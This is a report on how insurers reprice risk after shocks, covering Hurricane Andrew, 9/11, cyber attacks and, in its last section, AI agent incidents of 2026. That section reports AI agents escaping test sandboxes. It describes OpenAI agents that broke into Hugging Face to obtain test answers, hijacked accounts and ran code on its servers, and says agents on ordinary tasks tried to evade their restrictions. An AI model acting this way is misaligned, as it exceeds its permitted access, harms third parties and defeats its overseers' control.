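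In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, AIR's founder, Karen Clark (1992), called it "somewhat disturbing" that so many people were treating Andrew as a freak storm. If Clark was right, insurers already had the evidence they needed but failed to consider the possibility of a $15 billion hurricane.

AIR counts 11 insurers that became insolvent after Andrew, while AXA XL's *Remembering Hurricane Andrew's lessons, 30 years later* cites at least 16. The failures left nearly 25,000 unpaid claims worth $500 million, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007). The industry as a whole was never in danger, since Andrew used up roughly a tenth of its capital of about $160 billion.

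The most lasting change came after Andrew, when reinsurers widely adopted catastrophe models and primary insurers followed. These models simulate thousands of possible storms and estimate the damage each would do to the buildings an insurer covers, producing a range of losses with a probability for each. They existed before Andrew, but few insurers relied on them. Fortune's *A new way to bet on disasters* (1997) describes a group of new reinsurers in Bermuda that specialised in storms and earthquakes and set their prices with these models.

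Reinsurance prices rose steeply but not for long. Froot and O'Connell measure the price as the premium per dollar of expected loss, and in 1993 it was five to seven times its historical average. Andrew only partly explains that multiple. Prices had been climbing since the mid-1980s, after several windstorms and then Hugo, and the historical average was low because reinsurers had sometimes charged less than the expected loss. Prices more than doubled during 1992–94, when catastrophe losses exceeded the total for the previous 43 years. Prices then began to fall, although a major earthquake had hit Los Angeles in January 1994. The worst of this *hard market*, a period when cover is expensive and scarce, lasted about two years after the storm.

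### 11 September

Before 2001, American insurers covered terrorism without charging for it. Richard Hillman, a director at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, told a House subcommittee that insurers had thought the risk too low to identify or price separately (Hillman 2002, *Terrorism Insurance*). Trout notes that earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars without prompting much reaction from American insurers. The insured loss from 11 September was estimated at about $50 billion in Hillman's testimony and about $40 billion two years later. Hillman expected reinsurers to pay around two-thirds.

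Reinsurers were the first to stop covering terrorism. Regulators do not control the wording of reinsurance contracts, and most of these contracts seem to have expired at the start of January 2002, so reinsurers could exclude terrorism from the new ones. Primary insurers could not withdraw as quickly, because they generally had to honour a policy until its renewal date, give 30 to 60 days' notice of a major change, and in most states get a regulator's approval for new wording. An insurer could therefore lose its reinsurance in January and still owe terrorism cover on policies that ran until December.

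The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, drafted an exclusion in October 2001 and filed it in every state. The first version excluded all terrorism losses, however small. State regulators objected that this was too broad, and once it looked as though Congress would not act that year, their national association helped to negotiate a narrower version. It applied only if an attack caused more than $25 million of insured damage in total or, for liability policies, killed or seriously injured at least 50 people. A shop with $20,000 of broken windows would be covered if the attack caused $24 million of insured damage in total, but would get nothing if it caused $26 million. The exclusion applied to attacks with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons regardless of size.

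By 22 February 2002, less than six months after the attacks, 45 states had approved the exclusion. Regulators' main motive was to keep insurers solvent. Their association calculated that a $25 million loss would threaten any of 886 insurers, about 44% of those selling commercial cover, if that insurer bore it alone. The five states that held out were California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas, which made up more than 35% of the commercial market. They worried about small businesses, the low threshold and a definition of terrorism that might include vandalism. Even where regulators approved the exclusion, insurers still had to cover some terrorism losses. Nearly every state required workers' compensation insurance to cover injuries at work whatever the cause, and about 30 required the same of property insurance for fires.

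One developer with over a hundred ordinary buildings on the East Coast had been paying $1 million a year for $300 million of cover per property, including terrorism. Its new quote was $5 million for the same cover without terrorism. The only separate terrorism policy it could find cost $1,125,000 for $75 million of cover. At that price, the insurer would break even on claims if an attack used up the full $75 million once every 67 years. Trout reports that the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Hillman lists several building projects and property sales that stalled because lenders insisted on terrorism cover, though the GAO could not verify each story. The Congressional Research Service found that the worst predictions for the wider economy had not come true by early 2002.

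Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in November 2002. The act voided exclusions for the foreign terrorism it covered and required commercial insurers to offer this cover on much the same terms as their other cover. In return, the government promised to pay most of the losses from any attack the Treasury certified. Under the 2003 formula, described in GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2004), each insurer would pay a deductible equal to 7% of its previous year's premiums, plus 10% of its losses above that. The government would pay the other 90%, until the industry's total losses reached $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $500 million of claims would pay $70 million plus $43 million, leaving $387 million for the government. The government could recover some of this through a surcharge on commercial policies.

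By 2004 terrorism cover was generally available again, even for landmark buildings in big cities. But surveys suggested that only 10% to 30% of commercial policyholders were buying it, and the GAO found that insurers had made no progress towards a reliable way of pricing the risk. Congress had meant the programme to last three years while the private market recovered. Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, reports that both chambers have now approved versions of another seven-year extension, though in early December 2026 Newsroom America still listed a House vote on the bill as upcoming. TRIA restored supply, but it probably also reduced the pressure on insurers to learn how to price terrorism themselves.

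### Two explanations for a price jump

Why do prices jump after a disaster? One explanation is that insurers revise their probabilities, as credibility theory describes, and charge accordingly.

The other explanation is that the disaster reduces insurers' capital. Suppose a reinsurer has $1 billion of capital and pays out $400 million after a hurricane. It can safely support only about 60% as much business as before, even if its estimate of hurricane risk hasn't changed. If many reinsurers are in the same position, cover becomes scarce and buyers bid up the price.

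The capital explanation works only if new money is slow to arrive. High prices should attract investors, but investors can't easily tell whether a reinsurer that asks for money is temporarily short or badly run. The economist Jeremy Stein, in a comment printed with Froot and O'Connell's paper, adds that holding idle capital must also have a cost, because otherwise reinsurers could avoid the problem by holding a huge reserve in advance. He suggests two such costs, tax on the interest and shareholders' fear that managers with billions to spare will waste the money on bad policies.

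It is hard to tell the two explanations apart from prices alone, since both predict a rise. The amount of cover that people buy does not settle it either, because researchers have to measure both price and quantity against a fixed estimate of expected losses. If everyone decides that hurricanes are twice as likely as that estimate implies, a fair premium doubles, and so does the measured price. An insurer that responds by keeping more of the smaller losses itself will appear to be buying less reinsurance, even if it is passing on as much risk as before by its own estimate.

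### Froot and O'Connell's test

Froot and O'Connell distinguished between two explanations for the higher prices by looking at which insurers paid them. Reinsurers should learn little about Californian earthquakes from a Florida hurricane. If prices rise because reinsurers have revised their probabilities, the increase should therefore fall mainly on insurers with a lot of hurricane risk. If prices rise because capital is short, all insurers should pay more, because the same capital backs both hurricane and earthquake cover.

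They had data on 489 reinsurance contracts from 1970 to 1994, all arranged by the broker Guy Carpenter. To estimate the expected loss on each one, they fitted statistical distributions to American catastrophes since 1949, simulated 1,250 years of disasters, and worked out what the contract would have paid in each year. They then estimated an equation that, in simplified form, is:

change in price = *β* × (recent catastrophe losses) + *γ* × (recent losses × the insurer's exposure to that kind of loss)

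If only capital matters, *β* is positive and *γ* is zero. If only revised probabilities matter, *γ* is positive and *β* is zero.

When Froot and O'Connell measured exposure by each insurer's market share in a region, they found that a $10 billion catastrophe raised reinsurance prices by about 19% for all insurers over the next year. An insurer with the entire market in the affected region would pay only about 4% more on top of that, and this extra effect was not statistically significant. When they measured exposure by type of disaster, prices rose by about 40% for all insurers, with no sign that more exposed insurers paid more. Insurers bought between 5% and 16% less reinsurance. After Andrew itself, prices rose most for the insurers with the *least* exposure to hurricanes. Froot and O'Connell conclude that lost capital explains most of the price movement and that revised probabilities explain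 a little.

Stein points out that their measures of exposure are rough, which makes *γ* look too small and *β* too large, but doubts that this could explain such a strong result. The test's assumption that reinsurers learn nothing about earthquakes from a hurricane is a more serious concern. Reinsurers learned from Andrew that their methods were bad, and they had used similar rules of thumb for other disasters. A reinsurer that had just been wrong about the worst possible hurricane had good reason to distrust its figure for the worst possible earthquake. It would then raise all its prices, and the increase would appear in the test as an effect of lost capital.

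Prices fell after 1994 even though insurers still considered hurricanes dangerous, which is some evidence for the capital explanation. But it isn't decisive, since better models may also have reduced the extra amount that reinsurers charged for uncertainty.

The same reasoning helps explain what happened after 11 September, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The developer's premium rose fivefold for a policy that no longer covered terrorism, which looks like the effect of a capital shortage. Commercial premiums were already rising before the attacks, so the attacks do not explain the whole increase. But a capital shortage cannot explain why terrorism cover in particular became so hard to find while other cover remained available at a higher price. Insurers must have changed their view of terrorism risk or decided that they could not estimate it.

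### An incident that costs insurers nothing

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment, does something that nobody knew agents could do, and causes no insured loss. The two explanations make very different predictions:

| | Revised probabilities | Lost capital |
|---|---|---|
| Do terms change? | Yes, if the incident surprised insurers | No, because insurers have paid nothing |
| Which policies? | Those exposed to similar agents | None |
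| For how long? | Until new evidence changes insurers' minds | Not applicable |

If insurers tighten their terms after an incident such as an agent breaking out of a test, lost capital cannot be the reason. The change should also affect only policies that might have to pay for harm caused by agents. Insurers would have no reason to raise the price of a bakery's fire cover, for example.

Capital can still matter indirectly. An insurer with $100 million of capital that sets aside $10,000 for each policy can support 10,000 policies. If the incident convinces the insurer that one flaw could affect many customers at once, it might set aside $50,000 for each policy, and the same capital would support only 2,000. Cover would become scarce even though nobody had lost any money. Because this shortage would come from a change in belief, it could last much longer than the one after Andrew, which new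 capital could relieve.

Froot and O'Connell's result is therefore little reason to expect insurers to ignore incidents that cause no claims. They studied prices after large losses in a market where hurricanes were already a known risk. The exclusions of 2001 are probably a better guide to what insurers do when they discover a risk that they had been covering without charging for it.

### Why buyers forget

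Buyers react to disasters too. Gallagher (2014) studied purchases of flood insurance across the United States in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for homes that have flooded, so a jump in purchases after a flood reflects a change in demand, not price.

In communities hit by a large flood, the number of policies per person rose above its level in the year before the flood, by 8% in the year of the flood and 9% a year later. The effect then faded, and after nine years it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

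Homeowners who used all the available information should hardly have reacted to a new flood, because most communities have decades of flood records and one more flood adds little information. Gallagher simulated buyers who considered every major flood since 1958 and could not reproduce the jump and later decline in purchases. That pattern fits better if people forget old floods, or if newcomers know only about the floods since they arrived. The evidence on newcomers is mixed. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities, but counties with many new arrivals did not show the larger initial jump that this explanation would suggest.

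Publicity alone also increased purchases of flood insurance. Communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with a flooded community increased their purchases by about a third as much as the flooded community did. They reacted just as strongly when the flooded community had a very different flood history from their own, which suggests that they didn't consider how relevant the news was to them. Firms that read about another company's rogue agent may well react similarly, although a firm with a broker and a risk manager should judge the relevance somewhat better than a household.

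Insurers' reactions last longer, partly because an exclusion stays in a standard form until someone removes it, whereas a flood policy lapses unless the homeowner renews it each year. After 11 September, insurers broadened their exclusions for nuclear, biological and chemical attacks, which stayed in place even after TRIA restored other terrorism cover. Insurers also keep records and build models, so what they learn can outlast the people who learned it. Their prices do come down, as they did after 1994, but returning capital can lower them even if nobody has forgotten the disaster.

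Insurers can forget too, as the $7 billion hurricane limit shows. But after a shock, demand for cover tends to peak when insurers are least willing to sell it, and many buyers may have lost interest by the time insurers start selling it again.

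## How did cyber insurance change after major attacks?

Hurricane Andrew and 11 September each caused insurers one very large loss. Cyber insurers have faced a new kind of attack every few years since 2013, so researchers can compare how one market reacted to several different shocks. CSIS also calls the history of cyber insurance the industry's main mental model for what will happen with AI.

After each attack, insurers could change the price, the policy wording, the conditions buyers had to meet, or the amount of cover they offered, but they rarely changed all four at once.

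### Retail and health data breaches, 2013 to 2015

Hackers exposed tens of millions of payment cards at the American retailers Target in 2013 and Home Depot in 2014. In early 2015, another attack compromised the records of about 79 million customers of the health insurer Anthem. The Star's *Cyber insurance premiums rocket after high-profile attacks* (2015) reports that Target expected its insurers to pay only $90 million of the $264 million its breach cost. Home Depot expected its insurers to pay $100 million of its $232 million in costs.

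Prices rose quickly, especially for companies that resembled the victims. In the first half of 2015, retailers paid 32% more on average, and other industries 19% more, according to the broker Marsh's *Benchmarking Trends* (2015). Premiums tripled for some health insurers that had been hacked.

This pattern looks more like a change in insurers' beliefs than a shortage of capital. Marsh called capacity "abundant" at the time. Marsh's *Addressing Cyber Risk* (2017) reports that the total insurers said they could offer grew from over $890 million in 2014 to over $1.4 billion in 2017. The 19% increase elsewhere is harder to interpret. Underwriters may have concluded that hackers would soon turn to other industries, but the figure also includes hospitals and health insurers. Demand was rising too, as the number of Marsh's American clients that bought separate cyber policies grew by 32% in a year.

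The companies that most wanted cyber cover had trouble buying it, even though the market as a whole had plenty of capacity. Even the largest insurers would not sell a risky customer more than $100 million of cover. Anthem found its renewal quotes "prohibitively expensive" and got $100 million of cover only by agreeing to pay the first $25 million of the costs of any future attack. If that attack had cost $264 million, as Target's did, Anthem would have paid $164 million itself.

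Insurers also began to set conditions. They pressed retailers to encrypt card data from end to end and to use tokenisation, which replaces a card number with a stand-in that is useless to a thief. Ben Beeson of the broker Lockton warned that retailers without such measures would struggle to get insurance, and AIG turned some clients away.

The price rises did not last. PropertyCasualty360's *More companies are buying cyber coverage, Marsh says* (2016) reports that they were already smaller in the second half of 2015 and that competition stayed strong outside the most exposed industries. By 2018, Marsh was reporting that the increases of the previous years were generally reversing, as Ayers (2018) writes in *Amid flat or lower cyber prices, brokers see demand for coverage soar*.

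### NotPetya and the policies that paid for it

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to at least 64 countries. Attackers had broken into the maker of M.E.Doc, a program that companies in Ukraine use to send tax data to the government, and hidden a back door in the program's updates. The American drug company Merck had a server in Ukraine that fetched those updates automatically. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000, as the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, recounts in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). It encrypted their files and displayed a ransom demand, and Merck said production facilities went offline.

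Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* estimates that the 2017 NotPetya attack cost the world economy about $10 billion and insurers more than $3 billion. WannaCry, another attack that year, did about $4 billion of economic damage but cost insurers only $50–60 million. NotPetya cost insurers far more because it hit a few large companies with large property policies. Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss* puts the insured total just under $3.3 billion, with roughly $2 billion from Merck and $1 billion from three other companies.

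About 90% of that total fell on policies that insurers had not written as cyber insurance. Merck's cyber policy paid $250 million, while its property policies accounted for $1.75 billion. The $1.75 billion is the full limit of those property policies, so the estimate seems to be based on their paying in full. Merck later settled with its insurers on confidential terms, and the true cost may be lower.

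If 90% of the loss fell elsewhere, cyber policies paid only about $330 million, most of it to one company. Cyber prices barely moved. These are Marsh's averages for American buyers, each compared with a year earlier:

| Quarter | Change in cyber price |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2015 (after the retail and health breaches) | +20% |
| Second quarter of 2017 (NotPetya struck in its last week) | −1.5% |
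| Third quarter of 2017 | −1.1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2017 | +0.6% |
| First quarter of 2018 | −1.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2018 | −0.6% |

Marsh's *Global Insurance Market Index* attributed the flat prices of late 2017 to new insurers entering the market and existing ones expanding. The fourth-quarter rise is too small to count as a reaction to NotPetya, particularly since prices fell again the next quarter. Property insurance prices rose at the end of 2017, but Marsh attributed this to hurricanes and wildfires.

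Buyers reacted more than insurers did. Marsh's clients bought an average of $20.9 million of cyber cover in 2018, 11% more than in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Prices Drop, While Demand, Supply, Awareness Continue to Grow* (2019). Some had little choice, because other insurers would no longer cover income lost to network intrusions. Cyber insurers thus took on the kind of loss that had just cost property insurers billions, while charging slightly less than the year before.

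### The war exclusion in court

Merck's 26 property policies together provided $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible. They insured "all risks" of physical damage not specifically excluded, and counted the corruption of computer data as physical damage. The food company Mondelez lost more than $100 million after NotPetya hit 1,700 of its servers and 24,000 laptops. SC Media reports that its property policy with Zurich covered harm from the "malicious introduction of machine code". Because these policies were so explicit, "silent cover", the term analysts usually use for these losses, fits them poorly. The insurers had agreed to cover damaged data but apparently had not anticipated so much damage at once.

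Zurich and most of Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. Merck's policies excluded damage caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. A consultant for Merck's insurers had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya. Merck disputed this, but the courts never had to decide, because they held that the exclusion would not apply even if Russia was responsible.

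The insurers argued that "hostile" should have its broad dictionary sense, so that the exclusion would cover any government act showing ill will or a desire to harm. The wording gave them some support, since the exclusion applied in peacetime as well as in war. Its purpose also helps their case. War exclusions exist because insurers cannot evaluate the risks of war, according to an earlier New Jersey decision that the appeal court quotes. An attack that spreads across 64 countries in a day is similarly hard to price.

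Under New Jersey law, however, the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguities in the buyer's favour. The appeal court found that this exclusion required military action. Among the older cases it reviewed, courts had applied a similar exclusion to a milk-processing plant near Saigon that burned down after a military aircraft dropped a flare, but not to an airliner that hijackers blew up after landing. No court had applied such a clause outside a clear war or concerted military action. NotPetya had reached Merck through commercial accounting software.

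The trial judge, who ruled for Merck in December 2021, had noted that both sides knew cyberattacks, including those by governments, were becoming more common. Yet the insurers "did nothing to change the language" of an exclusion that had been virtually the same for years, so the judge found that Merck could reasonably assume it applied only to traditional warfare.

The appeals court upheld that ruling in May 2023. By then many of Merck's insurers had settled, and the remaining eight were disputing about $699 million. The court declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover, so an insurer could still argue that it covers an attack on a military target in wartime.

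Merck settled with the last insurers in January 2024, just before oral argument in the New Jersey Supreme Court (Bloomberg Law, *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim*, 2024). As a result, there was no ruling from the state's highest court, which would have carried more weight than a lower court's. Mondelez and Zurich had already settled in October 2022, on the day their two-week trial was due to close (Wood, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*, 2022).

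### Lloyd's rewrites the exclusion

On 16 August 2022, more than five years after NotPetya, Lloyd's of London told the insurers in its market to exclude state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. The rule applied from 31 March 2023 unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise, as Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) explains.

Lloyd's was worried about accumulation, where one event causes losses on many policies. In *State backed cyber attack wordings*, an update from the market's chief underwriting officer, Turk (2024) argues that governments may design attacks to disrupt other countries, so these attacks could cause systemic failures.

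Insurers responded with many different clauses, which Lloyd's sorted into seven types. The differences matter a great deal to a company like Merck. Suppose a government launches an attack that seriously impairs Ukraine's ability to function, and the malware also damages a factory in New Jersey. The United States is not at war with anyone. The four main types would treat the factory's claim as follows:

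| Clause | If the attack is not part of a war | If it is part of a war with Ukraine | Status at Lloyd's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Type 2 | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Type 3 | Covered | Excluded | Allowed |
| Type 4 | Covered | Covered | Barred from January 2025 |

Type 1 clauses exclude every state-backed cyberattack, while Type 2 clauses still cover attacks that happen outside a war and do not seriously impair a country. Type 5 changes the test for serious impairment, and Type 6 consists of temporary exceptions. Type 7 is any clause that breaks the rules, or no clause at all. Lloyd's barred Type 7 from new and renewed policies from July 2024. Insurers can still cover cyberattacks in a conventional war, but only through a clear and separate grant of cover.

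The last of these changes took effect more than seven years after NotPetya. Competition probably explains part of the delay, since an insurer that adds an exclusion alone may lose customers to rivals without one. In 2022, some Lloyd's insurers thought the rule made them uncompetitive because insurers outside Lloyd's did not have to follow it (DAC Beachcroft, *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions*, 2024). Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, supported the exclusion.

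NotPetya may not have been the immediate cause of the Lloyd's rule either. Lloyd's acted eight months after the trial court ruled for Merck and six months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* treats the invasion as the background to the rule. Lloyd's also changed a kind of policy that had paid only about a tenth of NotPetya's insured cost. The rule was mainly a precaution against a future catastrophe.

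### The ransomware wave, 2019 to 2021

The biggest price rises in the history of cyber insurance followed an increase in ransomware attacks rather than a single famous attack. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, was already familiar by 2019. Over the next two years, criminals used it successfully more often, and each attack cost more.

The gamma model suits this sort of change well. Suppose an insurer expects one ransomware claim a year for every 100 policies, and is as confident in that rate as if it had seen 10 claims in 1,000 policy-years. It sells 1,000 policies and receives 25 claims in the first year and 30 in the second. Its estimate rises to 35/2,000, or 1.75 claims per 100 policies, and then to 65/3,000, or about 2.2. Each claim in the first year adds only 0.05 claims per 100 policies to the estimate, yet after two years the estimate has more than doubled.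 If the average claim also becomes 50% more expensive, the expected loss per policy is more than three times as high as at the start. (The numbers are illustrative.)

Actual prices rose on a similar scale. American buyers who renewed in the third quarter of 2021 paid an average of 96% more than a year earlier, and those who renewed in the fourth quarter paid 130% more, according to Marsh's figures in Insurance Journal's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Keep Moderating, With Exception of Cyber* (2022). At the fourth-quarter average, a $100,000 premium became $230,000. British prices rose by 73% and 92% in the same quarters. Most companies renew once a year, so they would have paid only one of these increases.

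The full cost of the attacks took some time to emerge. S&P Global (2022) reports that severe claims at the start of 2021 partly reflected settlements from 2020 and earlier years. An insurer that looked only at what it had already paid would have reacted too late, so underwriters had reason to raise prices as soon as the number of reported claims began to rise.

Capacity fell this time, unlike after the retail breaches or NotPetya. Fewer insurers offered cyber cover in 2021, according to Hogan Lovells. Marsh's *Global insurance markets* attributes a 65% price rise in continental Europe to both ransomware claims and reduced capacity. Prices therefore probably rose both because insurers thought attacks had become more likely and because less capital was available to back the risk.

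Insurers also changed policy terms. Marsh describes higher deductibles and narrower cover, so the rise in premiums understates the rise in cost to the buyer. For example, if a company's premium rose from $100,000 to $230,000 and its ransomware limit fell from $10 million to $5 million, each dollar of ransomware cover would cost 4.6 times as much.

The conditions for coverage became much more demanding. Underwriters wanted more information at renewal and looked closely at a company's security controls. Their best-known demand was for multi-factor authentication, which makes a stolen password much less useful by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Insurers also commonly asked for backups stored offline, so that a victim could restore its files without paying, and for software that detects suspicious activity on individual computers. CSIS writes that underwriters'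 questionnaires had in effect become a security checklist for companies, but this doesn't show whether the required controls reduced losses.

Many claims give insurers a better basis for requiring specific security measures than a single event does. With a few hundred ransomware claims, an underwriter can check whether victims were less likely than other customers to use multi-factor authentication. NotPetya was too unusual to show which ordinary precautions would have helped, because it arrived through a trusted supplier's software update.

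### Why 2024 did not stop prices falling

In February 2024 a ransomware attack disabled Change Healthcare, which processes payments for a large share of American hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. In July a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. In each case, one supplier's failure harmed thousands of its customers, the kind of accumulation of losses that insurers fear most. Yet American cyber insurance prices were down by an average of 5% in the last quarter of 2024, according to Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally*. Total premiums fell by 7% over the year, even though the number of claims rose by almost 40%.

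Business Insurance calls this the first quarterly fall in prices after seven years of increases, but that conflicts with Marsh's figures for 2017 and 2018. InsurTech Insights' *Global Cyber Insurance Prices Decline for the First Time Since 2018* reports that Marsh found global cyber prices had already fallen by 2% in the third quarter of 2023, so prices were probably falling before either event.

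Insurers could afford to let premiums fall. The increases of 2021 had been so large that a premium raised from $100,000 to $230,000 would still be $218,500 after a 5% cut. The industry's loss ratio for 2024 was 48.7%, so claims cost insurers about 49 cents of each premium dollar, leaving 51 cents for expenses and profit. That margin attracted competitors, and an insurer that raised prices after the CrowdStrike outage would have risked losing customers.

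The number of claims is also a poor measure of their cost, because a $20,000 claim counts as much as a $20 million one. Many cyber policies pay for lost income only after an outage has lasted several hours, so companies that restarted their computers quickly after the CrowdStrike outage probably had little to claim. A much worse event remained possible, but both events left insurers with enough profit to keep competing.

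### Claims up, prices down

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state insurance regulators, publishes a yearly report on the American cyber market. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, gives its figures for 2025. The comparison with 2024 uses those figures and the ones in Business Insurance:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
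|---|---|---|
| Total US premium | $9.14 billion | $9.46 billion |
| Premium of domestic insurers | $7.08 billion | $7.46 billion |
| Claims reported by domestic insurers | About 47,000 | 56,323 |
| Policies in force | 4.37 million | 5.84 million |
| Loss ratio | 48.7 | 53 |

Claims rose 20%, but the number of policies grew by about a third, so claims per policy fell by around 10%. That comparison is misleading because most of the new policies were endorsements, which add a little cyber cover to another kind of insurance. Endorsements make up 63% of policies but only 4% of premium.

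The cost of large claims is more worrying. The NAIC cites Chubb's figures showing that, at companies with at least $1 billion of revenue, the average claim doubled from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million, while the number of claims fell from 15 to 10 per 100 policies. Multiplying the two, the expected cost per policy rose by a third, from about $330,000 to $440,000. The average claim fell at small and medium-sized companies.

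Part of the rise in the loss ratio may come from the price cuts. If prices fell by 5% and claim costs stayed the same, the loss ratio would rise from 48.7 to 51.3, which is more than half of the increase to 53.

Premium grew mainly because the insurer Beazley moved a block of business from an offshore company to the United States. Without that move, premium was basically flat, according to the rating agency AM Best in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). AM Best also reports more third-party claims, in which someone else seeks compensation from the policyholder. These claims can take years to resolve, so the final losses for 2025 may be higher than the current loss ratio suggests.

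American cyber insurance prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row. The NAIC calls this "the inverse of the 2021 hard market". But S&P Global quotes Marsh, which found American prices close to flat in that quarter. British prices were still falling by an average of 7%, even after a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025.

### Do only paid losses move prices?

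Cyber insurers seem to ignore even spectacular attacks until they have to pay for them. Property insurers bore most of the cost of NotPetya, and cyber prices stayed flat. No single attack had made cyber insurers react, but the thousands of claims from the ransomware wave did.

The figures for 2024 and 2025 show that paid losses are not enough to raise prices. Christopher Graham of AM Best, quoted in Reinsurance News, says prices rose immediately after the ransomware surge but are now falling faster even as losses rise. The most likely reason is that insurers still make money. Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) reports that AM Best expects the business to remain profitable, with plenty of capacity. Claims seem to raise prices sharply only when they threaten the profits of many insurers at once. If an attack hurts only two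 or three insurers, the others can keep their prices low and take those insurers' customers.

Insurers can also raise prices for customers who have not caused them a loss. In 2015 they raised prices across the retail industry, including for companies that had not been hacked. They were still reacting to claims, but they generalised from a few victims to the companies most like them.

Unlike premiums, the wording of cyber policies has changed without large losses on those policies. Lloyd's removed cover for state-backed catastrophes even though NotPetya had cost cyber policies relatively little. Narrowing cover is also a form of repricing, although a premium index like Marsh's does not capture it. Judging by this record, an AI agent that does something alarming but causes no insured loss would probably have little immediate effect on cyber premiums. Insurers who took the incident seriously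 would be more likely to add an exclusion.

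## How did insurers respond to the AI agent incidents of 2026?

Judging by the history of cyber insurance, premiums should barely change when an AI agent does something alarming without causing an insured loss. The year 2026 was a good test of this prediction. From April onwards, AI developers repeatedly disclosed that agents had done things few insurers had accounted for in their premiums, and Marsh continued to measure cyber insurance prices every quarter.

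### Mythos, a capability without a victim

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Tech Newsday reported the news on 10 April in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). According to an October 2026 report by the Thai news outlet bangkokbiznews, Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it could find and attack unknown security flaws by itself.

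The announcement gave insurers evidence of what AI could do, but not of how often it would do it. The insurer that saw a 2% chance that agents were capable of serious break-outs might have raised that to 50% after the announcement. Its expected rate of serious events would then have risen from about 0.0015 a year to about 0.025, before anything had gone wrong. An actual break-out a few months later would only have doubled that estimate.

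Insurers also had reasons to raise their risk estimates by less. Anthropic had not released Mythos, so criminals could not use it, and companies can use the same ability to find their own security holes first. Mythos was also stronger evidence about hackers with better tools, whose attacks cyber policies already cover, than about agents that stray while doing their jobs.

In June, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI cyberattacks were months away. Insurance Business described the American insurance market as "flying blind on pricing" in the headline of *Spy chiefs say AI cyberattacks are months away* (2026).

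### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents running on these models left the test environment and reached the internet. They worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

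The dates come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, but staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 8 July | Agents in the July tests reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
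| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intruder itself. It could tell that an AI model was responsible but not which one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

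In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, before the July break-in. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor the researchers found any link between the probing and the break-in. OpenAI had described part of the May activity in its August report, but the researchers thought the probing went further than OpenAI had described.

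Claims Journal wrote in August that the incidents disclosed by then had caused no reported damage. The incidents still cost money. Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, the kind of forensic work that cyber policies normally pay for. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. None of this amounts to a large insured loss, and there is no public record of a claim.

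### What the break-in could teach an underwriter

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but experts disagree about how far they departed from their instructions. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward argues that the agent cheated to do what OpenAI had asked. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

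The disagreement matters for pricing. If Woodward is right, the danger may be mostly confined to agents whose job is hacking, which few policyholders run. If Hobbhahn is right, any agent with a long and frustrating task might do something similar. OpenAI's own account supports Hobbhahn's view. In May, agents with ordinary tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet or finding a file about proteins, also tried to get around their restrictions. Axios adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes accidentally rewarded this sort of behaviour.

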